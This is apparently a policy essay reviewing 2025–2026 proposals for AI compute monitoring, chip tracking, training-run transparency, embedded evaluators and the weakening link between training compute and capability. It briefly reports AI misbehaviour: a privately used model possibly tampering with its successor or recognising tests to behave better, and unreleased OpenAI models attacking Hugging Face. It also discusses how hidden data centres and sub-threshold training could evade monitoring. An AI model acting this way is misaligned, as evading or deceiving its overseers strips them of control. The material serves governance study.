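Inspectors also have to recognise misuse. Today's chips don't save Shavit's fingerprints, so an inspector can confirm a chip's serial number and see that it works, but not what it did last month. For now, the method is more useful for finding missing chips than forbidden training. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. They expect little disruption, since one research centre already replaced about 0.45% of its chips each year because of faults. That is true for large owners, as a company with a million chips would send in 300, or 0.03%. But a company with 10,000 would have to send in nearly as many, about 3% of its stock, to give the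 same assurance that it hadn't sold 1% of its chips.

### Hidden data centres

Monitoring can fail even if inspectors do everything right at the sites they know about. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s while the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a hidden AI data centre must be to escape detection. Koopmanschap had co-written the Pause Button proposal the year before. The table lists their descriptions of sites by number of H100 chips and adds how long each site would need for a training run if every chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier example.

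| Chips | Power | Signs visible from outside | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-based cooling equipment, unusual on so small a building | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 9½ months |

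One estimate is that satellites and other methods can find most sites with 10,000 chips or more if nobody tries to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The estimate rests on a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all the smaller ones.

Small hidden sites are a much bigger problem for a strict global ban with a low compute threshold than for a government that wants to know about the next frontier model. A site small enough to escape detection by satellite would take years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a developer hiding a run that large would need to link about 30 sites of 1,000 chips each to finish in 100 days. But one of the international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a single hidden site could complete a run of about that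 size in a month.

A state that actively hides its work could do more. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and thought roughly a million chips might still be unaccounted for after further tracing. A million chips in one place could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days. That scenario is an extreme upper limit, since the missing chips probably belong to many owners.

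The usual reply is to keep new chips from disappearing by registering each one when it leaves the factory. Investigators would then have to search only for chips sold earlier. Large sites also need many employees, any of whom might reveal what they know. These are good answers for the long run, but they don't help much in the first few years, when most of the world's chips will predate the register.

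### Cost and secrecy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces US export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for it for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald thought this would not fully make up the shortfall. They proposed that exporters and accredited auditors do much of the work, and that BIS use the cheap location checks to decide where to send inspectors. Belfield expected the burden on industry to be small because only a few companies train frontier models, each once or twice a year.

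These answers are convincing for finding chips and identifying customers, but the cost of verifying what the chips compute is much less certain. Several designs need new devices in every large data centre and separate secure computers on which inspectors can rerun part of the computation.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Sastry and colleagues warned that a regulator with reports on every large run would know the state of the art across the industry and become a prime target for spies. Officials could also take what they learned to a competitor. Shavit's fingerprints are one answer, since inspectors can compare them without seeing the model. He also suggested that owners remove storage devices and send chips to a neutral site, so inspectors need not enter the data centre. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to projects that use thousands of chips, which would exempt researchers with small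 clusters.

Nobody has finished building the best protections for secrets. A government that begins monitoring now can collect chip counts and locations and customer names, which reveal fairly little about how a model works. To learn what the chips are doing, it will probably have to send inspectors who can see almost everything.

### Watching how companies divide their compute

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. The next month, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested that the government regulate how each company divides its compute, not only how much goes into a single training run.

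Under its main example, a company would have to devote at least 70% of its compute to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose results and code it publishes, with a few exceptions. This would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The company could keep earning money from its existing models while research on stronger ones slowed down.

The publication rule is meant to discourage companies from counting capability research as safety research. Much research improves both, and the AI Futures Project doubted that a regulator could separate the two. Under the rule, a company that used its safety share to make its models stronger would pay for all the computing and then have to give the results to its competitors. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it if the published work proved useful. If the rule required too much openness, a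 company might keep its newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

Outside auditors with extensive internal access would check the shares. The company would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from other firms, because it could otherwise have a customer's computers do part of its research. The proposal relies on openness inside the company at least as much as on tracking chips.

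The rule would slow large training runs without preventing them. A company with a million chips would have 5%, or 50,000, left for capability research, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days instead of three. That number would grow as the company bought more chips. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure the abilities of companies' internal models and adjust the percentages.

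The group would start with percentages rather than direct judgements of risk, because auditors can check percentages more objectively and a government would find it harder to use them against a company it disliked. But it admits that fixed percentages would gain time mostly while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is less useful. In the long run it would rather limit the risk each company may take, as estimated by independent assessors, though this would require competent assessors. IFP has proposed an alternative in which companies would move compute away from automated AI research only after that research crossed a danger threshold.

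The AI Futures Project estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped improving their models, so a purely American rule could gain only about that much time. The group thought auditors inside companies would be enough for a domestic rule. An agreement with China would need hardware that can withstand a state's attempts to cheat, and a way to deal with undeclared chips. Team members disagreed about whether strict limits would do good now, but all wanted to begin with a moderate trial.

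## The case for transparency about training runs first

Chip records can show that a company has done a very large training run, but not what the model can do or what went wrong during the run. People who put training-run transparency first want developers to supply that information so that governments can decide what else to require.

An investigation at Anthropic illustrates their point. From August to October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, studied how quickly the company was progressing. The team saw test results for unreleased models and figures on computing and staff, and it interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.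 METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

The doubling is uncertain, since other ways of analysing the tests give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. But a government that had only counted Anthropic's chips would have had little chance of noticing any change. Public test results were also inconclusive. In August, IFP noted that Anthropic's own tests showed a faster trend but Epoch AI's independent tests did not.

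### Information before rules

Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball made an early version of this case in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, and Ball was then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center. They disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but they agreed that nobody knew whether AI in the next decade would matter about as much as the word processor or surpass people in general. Companies were doing the most advanced research and rarely publishing it, so the public could support a badly aimed law or fail to demand one it needed. Kokotajlo and Ball preferred disclosure to other regulation because it had a smaller downside and a better chance of wide support.

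They proposed four measures. A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new ability in a model, without explaining how it had produced that ability. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, so that users could tell a fault from intended behaviour. It would publish its safety case, the reasoning behind its belief that a model won't cause a catastrophe, with sensitive details removed. No regulator would have to approve the safety case, but outside scientists could point out its mistakes. The last measure was legal protection for employees who report violations or extreme risks.

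Anthropic turned similar ideas into an outline for a law in July 2025. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) presents disclosure as an interim step, since agreed safety standards might take years and test methods go out of date within months. Under the company's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a large developer would publish its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, name an officer responsible for the plan, and certify that it was following the plan. When it released a new model, it would also publish a system card summarizing the model's tests and safeguards.

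Anthropic wanted to exempt smaller companies and had discussed cutoffs such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models. One advantage of this approach is that a company's duties still apply when a dangerous training run stays below a compute threshold.

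Such a law would add little burden because leading companies already publish much of what it would require. For the same reason, it would reveal little at first. Its main immediate effect would be to stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models become more powerful.

The larger benefit would come when lawmakers used the information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues expected safety reports to help governments design better-targeted rules and help developers manage their risks. Disclosure also helps outsiders judge weight security. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic had no plan to reach the security needed for human-level AI by 2026, when its chief executive had predicted such AI would arrive.

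### What companies would disclose

By August 2026, IFP was asking for information about how far AI had taken over AI research, which Anthropic's framework had not covered. It warned that this automation could speed up progress quickly and with little notice. The table lists the five kinds of information IFP thought outsiders needed.

| Information | Example | How IFP would obtain it |
|---|---|---|
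| General abilities and the science of AI | How much a model improves when its developer spends more compute on post-training | Voluntary publication |
| Abilities useful in AI research | Test scores for debugging code or choosing experiments | Voluntary publication |
| A company's use of AI in its own research | How often people review the AI's work, and how the company divides its compute | Voluntary publication |
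| Risk management and incidents | What the company does to follow its safety framework | Law |
| Intended behaviour | The document describing the values a model should follow | Law |

IFP thought companies could publish far more than they do. As recently as 2020, OpenAI described the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in detail. Leading American and Chinese companies probably know the industry-wide technical measures already, so publishing them would tell these companies little. Details of one company's research are more sensitive, but IFP argued that the public interest in them outweighs commercial secrecy. It made an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

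If the public interest is that strong, it is odd to let the companies decide what to disclose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things too commercially sensitive to publish. How a company divides its compute is among the clearest signs of how hard it is working on stronger models, so companies seem least likely to volunteer the figures that would reveal the most about their plans.

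A government could require companies to submit these figures in confidence. IFP accepted this for particularly sensitive information but generally preferred publication, which lets outside researchers study the trends and make their own forecasts. A confidential report is useful only if the agency that receives it has enough skilled staff to understand it. IFP therefore wanted the government's AI testing office to place some of its staff inside the companies.

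### Before, during or after training

A notice filed before a training run comes too early to describe the model's abilities. Anthropic's 2025 framework required a system card only once a company released a model or gave an existing one a substantial new ability. Kokotajlo and Ball proposed disclosure when the company first observes a major new ability, which would cover the months when only employees use the model.

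Those months matter more as companies rely on unreleased models for their own work. Until recently, outside testers often received a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. While still in private use, a model with aims its developer didn't intend could tamper with its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors every use of the model, which testers can't learn from the model alone. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

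Apollo's main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI models, because the problem arose long before any final test would have happened. IFP pointed out that neither California's nor New York's transparency law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress the month before, would cover some private models, including those that have shown, without prompting, that they can substantially speed up AI research.

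Early reports are also less certain. A partly trained model may lose an ability or gain others before the run ends, and a company that reports every surprising result will raise false alarms. The delay between discovery and disclosure is therefore a choice, and the AI Futures Project treats it as one in *AI 2040 transparency plan*. A regulator could receive the first observation within days, and the public could receive a checked account some weeks later.

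### Who checks the reports

A developer's own report is the quickest form of disclosure, but its conclusions may be weak even if every statement in it is sincere. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

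The company's August report fared better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This points to a weakness in Kokotajlo and Ball's first measure, which requires a company to inform the public when a model reaches a major new ability as defined in the company's own safety plan. If the company interprets its test results too leniently and concludes that a model has not reached such an ability, it would not have to inform the public.

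Anthropic's 2025 framework would make it illegal for a company to lie about following its plan. The attorney general could seek penalties, and the company would have 30 days to correct a violation. That would deter deliberate deception, but it would not catch errors in an honest report based on a poor survey. An auditor who compares the report with internal records might find them, though a periodic audit can come months after the event.

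Whistleblowers can raise an alarm sooner because they already work at the company. Legal protection costs the government little, but it helps only if an employee notices the problem and is willing to risk a career to report it. What the law protects also matters. Anthropic wanted to ban false statements so that existing protections would apply to employees who reveal them. Kokotajlo and Ball wanted to protect reports of extreme risks as well, which would help a researcher who sees a danger that breaks no law.

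Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Six METR employees now do this at Anthropic, using the company's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can look for problems the company has not thought to report, and can start before it finishes a model.

The public sees much less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material. An earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.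 With a few marked exceptions, its redactions hid nothing important to the conclusions. Companies may be more open about their safeguards than about how fast they are progressing.

Negotiating over redactions also takes effort. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by the organiser of one such assessment, evaluators have to show in advance how every piece of information they want to publish bears on safety. The essay proposes that companies open up their research entirely, which would make rules much easier to write and enforce. It would also give every competitor the results, so companies are unlikely to agree to it voluntarily.

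*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objected that METR is too small and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant in a similar position would probably have to withdraw from an audit. More seriously, Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

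Events at OpenAI support this last point. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Two months later, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the access fell short of what Altman had promised. Evaluators can learn more than any other outsiders, but for now their access depends on the company's permission.

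### How Dario Amodei changed his mind

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he had supported transparency as the first step and later decided that it was no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024, he expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law might therefore have missed the worst risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety rules, and Amodei warned that requirements of little value could take 95% of the effort. So the company campaigned for disclosure laws, hoping that the evidence would later allow precise ones.

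Amodei changed his position after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose abilities posed serious risks to cybersecurity. He now wanted rules similar to those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Developers would also have to protect their weights and report incidents promptly.

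A simplified example shows how such a change of mind can make sense. Suppose that AI will cause harm worth 100 unless the right law prevents it, that any law costs 20, and that lawmakers must choose between two laws, only one of which would work. They choose correctly with probability c if they act now, and with probability r if they first require disclosures and learn from them. With probability h, the harm comes before the later law. Waiting for the disclosures is better when

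(1 − h)(100r − 20) > 100c − 20

If lawmakers can only guess now (c = 0.5) and disclosures would make the answer obvious (r = 1), they should wait if h is below 62.5%. If they are already 90% sure which law is right, they should wait only if h is below 12.5%. Amodei thought the dangers had become clearer and closer, and both changes favour acting. Poor disclosures also weaken the case for waiting. If they raise the chance of a correct choice from 50% to only 70%, the limit on h falls from 62.5% to 40%.

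Governments can keep collecting reports after they act. Anthropic's legislative proposal, summarized in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would keep the earlier disclosure duties and add regular reports on a developer's overall risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. That concern is a good reason for governments to set the thresholds themselves, but the evidence of cyber risk doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

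Three months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that developers would lose the ability to understand and control the results. He also took the attack on Hugging Face as a warning for the whole industry. He thought that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of models with similar faults might be able to take over computers across the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach safety researchers much, but he now thought an extra year or two could be very useful.

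Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, a step Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Disclosure again came first, but in 2025 Anthropic had wanted it as evidence for future laws, while Amodei now wanted evaluators to verify that companies were keeping their promises to slow down.

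In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, and pacing the frontier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would also try a voluntary speed limit, waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on stronger ones. Anthropic, which had campaigned for disclosure, had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve its safety training.

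### Knowledge without power

Suppose a company reports, accurately and on time, that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under Kokotajlo and Ball's proposals, nobody could stop the company from releasing the model. Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, the company would have to follow a safety plan, but it would have written that plan itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that even evaluators with full access may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions.

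Supporters of disclosure can reply that publicity changes what companies do. In his November essay, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but Altman's promise on embedded evaluators fits the pattern he describes, although OpenAI's first agreements delivered less than Altman promised.

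Information has also changed what politicians are willing to consider. Amodei thought that clear evidence of risk, along with a public backlash, had made them unusually open to new rules. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported at the end of November that federal legislation had largely stalled, although this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

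The power to block a release is of little use to a government that doesn't know which release to block. Khan found that OpenAI's plan lacks test methods and qualified assessors, and Amodei's has the same problem. Disclosure can begin while others develop the methods and train the assessors.

A better answer to the objection is to decide in advance what actions will follow a disclosure. IFP suggested that the government's testing office draft "if-then" commitments, under which a certain level of ability or risk would trigger safeguards or a decision about release. It proposed these only as guidelines, but Congress could make them binding in the same law that requires the reports.

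A transparency law strong enough to stop a dangerous model would lose some of disclosure's advantages, because it would be slower and more expensive than the one Anthropic proposed in 2025. Once a test result can block a product, the company has a reason to choose easier tests or interpret the results generously. Self-reports would no longer be enough, so the government would need evaluators whose access the company can't withdraw. Finding and training them takes longer than publishing a safety plan.

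## How well training compute still indicates dangerous capability

The FRONTIER Act and most plans for compute monitoring use training compute to decide which developers need attention, because a government can learn the planned amount before a run begins. That early notice is a reason to put monitoring first only if dangerous abilities keep appearing in large training runs.

A compute threshold can fail in two ways. A developer may build a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, and the government may never hear of it. Compute may also become a less reliable indicator of what a model can do, so that the government knows about the model but misjudges its capabilities. Missing a model is the more serious failure, since officials can still test a model they know about.

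### How the link weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, by choosing better training data and improving model design. Capabilities that once required more compute than a fixed threshold can therefore come to require less. A developer that could not afford to train a certain model two years ago may be able to today, without trying to evade any law.

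More computation during inference can also make up for less training. A model may write out longer reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Goemans and colleagues cite one such technique that let a 4-billion-parameter model match larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 with enough inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured.

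Extra inference compute therefore lets models trained below the threshold reach some capabilities that would otherwise require training above it, but the user needs that extra compute for every answer. A small number of answers takes little compute. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^20 FLOP to write a billion tokens. At the chip speed in the earlier example, that is about six chip-days, compared with 2.9 million chip-days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text, but a criminal planning one attack could still afford the chip time. A company that wanted to run millions of AI researchers around the clock would need a large and visible stock of chips.

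Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever led to success, mostly makes training compute a less clear indicator of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

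The effects of reinforcement learning and inference are hard to separate because developers scaled up both within the same few months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around that time on all but one of its measures, a coding test that gives models at most five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools.

A law that counts the whole training run includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. The largest developers would exceed the threshold anyway, so the government would know about their models but could not judge them by their compute. But if the law counts only new computation, a developer can produce a capable model below the threshold by improving one that another company has already trained. Ansari describes three ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a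 trained model. Legislators can close this gap by adding the compute used to train the original model, provided that the developer knows the figure.

Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance in a single field as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. A government that looks only at compute could easily miss a model trained with modest compute on unusual biological data.

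Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also produce capable models below the compute threshold. But the stronger model has to exist first, so a government that watches the leading developers has a chance to learn of a capability before distilled copies appear.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes a training run of 10^26 FLOP today. If better methods divide the compute needed by g each year, then after t years a developer needs

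10^26 / g^t

With g = 3, the requirement falls to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. That is far below the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and barely above the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk.

Several well-known estimates of g are close to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of roughly fourfold a year, and an estimate of about threefold from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025). The last is only indirect evidence about training, because Gundlach and colleagues derived it from the price of running models. They looked at open models to exclude the effects of competition and divided by the fall in hardware prices.

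A newer estimate comes from actual training runs. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public model designs and public data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. It found that better data had cut the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better designs had cut it 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about a 44-fold reduction in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

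| Estimate | g | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 2.8 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Amodei | 4 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |

The estimate of 1.9 is the most direct, but it is probably too low for model development as a whole, because it covers only pretraining and published methods, while much recent progress came later in training. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) analyzed 19 open-weight reasoning models and found that scores on a broad capability index rose 6.9 points a year among models with equally good pretraining. The best open-weight models improved about twice as fast overall, by 13.3 points a year.

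Efficiency gains can also depend on scale, which adds more uncertainty. Patel and Han's main comparison used runs of 10^19 FLOP, ten million times smaller than 10^26. They suspect that careful data selection helps large models less, which would make g smaller at the frontier. Other methods help large models more, so they are most useful to the largest developers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times at 10^25. The formula's constant g may therefore exaggerate how far the requirement will fall, because methods that work best at large scale lose some of their value as training runs shrink.

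A g between 2 and 4 seems reasonable for planning, but it could soon be too low. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled. If efficiency gains sped up as much, one year would bring two years' worth of gains, and g would rise from 3 to 9. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then be enough after about a year.

These differences affect how soon a hidden data centre could produce a model with the capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. As the section on monitoring showed, a site with 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A run of that size would be enough after roughly seven years if g = 1.9, four years if g = 3 and two years if g = 9.

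### Falling prices and falling loss

Two other trends look much faster, but neither is a direct estimate of g. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a hard science exam for $0.30 a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

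These figures measure the price of running a finished model, which also depends on competition. Companies can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else offers, which may explain why prices fall 75-fold a year when a performance level is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

The price of an answer can even fall because a developer uses more training compute. A small model is cheap to run, and a developer can improve it by training it on far more data than would be efficient if training were the only cost. Patel and Han write that frontier models exceed the most efficient amount by up to 100 times. Mistaking 13 for g would suggest that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today will need only 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP in two years, about a nineteenth of the amount given by g = 3. Cheaper answers still make it easier to replace training with inference.

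The other trend concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, the loss is the average of −ln p over a test text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, e^loss, is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures cover 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

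A developer can lower a model's loss by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. Suppose a new model reaches a loss that the old methods would have needed 15 times its predecessor's compute to reach. The developer may have used five times the compute three times as efficiently, or 15 times the compute with no gain in efficiency. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how much compute each run used.

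In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that needs no lasting change in g. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and moved on to larger runs. This is plausible, though gw presents it as the hypothesis that others should have to disprove rather than as an established fact.

The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artifact and that OpenAI acknowledged having little test data. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the curve. Broad capability indices do not show the same break. METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that this is still a hypothesis.

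### The largest developers still get there first

People who defend thresholds can accept that existing abilities take less compute to reach over time. They can still argue that a threshold only has to identify whoever reaches new abilities first, which is likely to remain one of the largest developers. Better methods also help the largest developers. If g = 3, a developer that increases its training compute fivefold each year gains as much annually as it would from a 15-fold increase with no new methods, while a rival whose compute stays the same gains only threefold.

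The leading companies are still increasing their spending on compute quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that this spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Patel and Han add that much research on model design mattered because it made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping training from breaking down.

The reply is convincing about how new abilities are discovered, but much less so about how they spread. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Such a model might have 30 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below both the American and European thresholds.

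Watching large runs could therefore give governments about a year's warning before a new ability becomes widely available. That is useful if they spend the year fixing software flaws or improving checks on orders for dangerous biological materials, but it does not give them lasting control over the ability. The estimate comes from general measures such as science questions and users' ratings, so the warning for a specific danger could be longer or shorter.

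### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

A rising threshold would keep the rules focused on the leading developers. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP would reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. But to track a particular dangerous ability, a government has to lower the threshold as the compute needed for that ability falls. If that requirement shrinks by a factor of three each year, the threshold would drop to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP over the same period. This is 225 times smaller than the first figure, so no single threshold can serve both purposes. Governments could require a simple notice above the lower threshold and expensive audits only above the higher one.

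Company-level triggers avoid much of this counting, because a duty that depends on a company's size or spending can cover its reinforcement learning, private use of models and inference as well as its pretraining. Goemans and colleagues recommend such rules in addition to rules for individual models. But company-level triggers can miss newcomers. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, so a trigger of $1 billion in annual compute spending would not have applied to it. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. A small group that improves a downloaded model could stay below any such trigger indefinitely.

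Chip records fit well with company-level rules because officials can use them to estimate how much compute a company controls, regardless of how the company uses it. The records should stay useful even if the size of a single training run becomes a poor guide to dangerous capability.

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they require a model that is at least partly trained. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Testers also cannot try every tool that someone might later connect to the model. Goemans and colleagues describe a more practical standard, which is to estimate what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. Officials still need a way to choose which models to test, and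 Ansari considers compute thresholds useful for that first selection.

Pachocki proposes loss as another common measure. Companies would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit accounts for better pretraining methods. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also saw drawbacks, including that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

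If Ivanov's results for open-weight models also apply to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A company might also raise its model's loss so that the model looks less capable than it is. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Comparing losses between companies is difficult even if everyone is honest, because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

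Monitoring inference would address abilities that appear only when a model is in use. Ansari examined 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and 15 of them already have a technical basis in commercial products. Cloud providers could extend their customer checks to people who rent finished models, but they would have to handle huge numbers of small requests. Examining those requests would intrude on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run. Ansari found none of the methods adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Someone who runs an open-weight model on privately owned computers needs no cloud provider and can remove the model's built-in protections by fine-tuning it.

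## How soon model weights can be protected against states

Under current plans, companies will not be able to secure their models against a hostile state until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If the work took only a few months, they could wait to start until they had a model dangerous enough to need that protection. The two leading American developers have reportedly only just reached, or narrowly missed, the level of security that stops organised criminals.

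### RAND's five security levels

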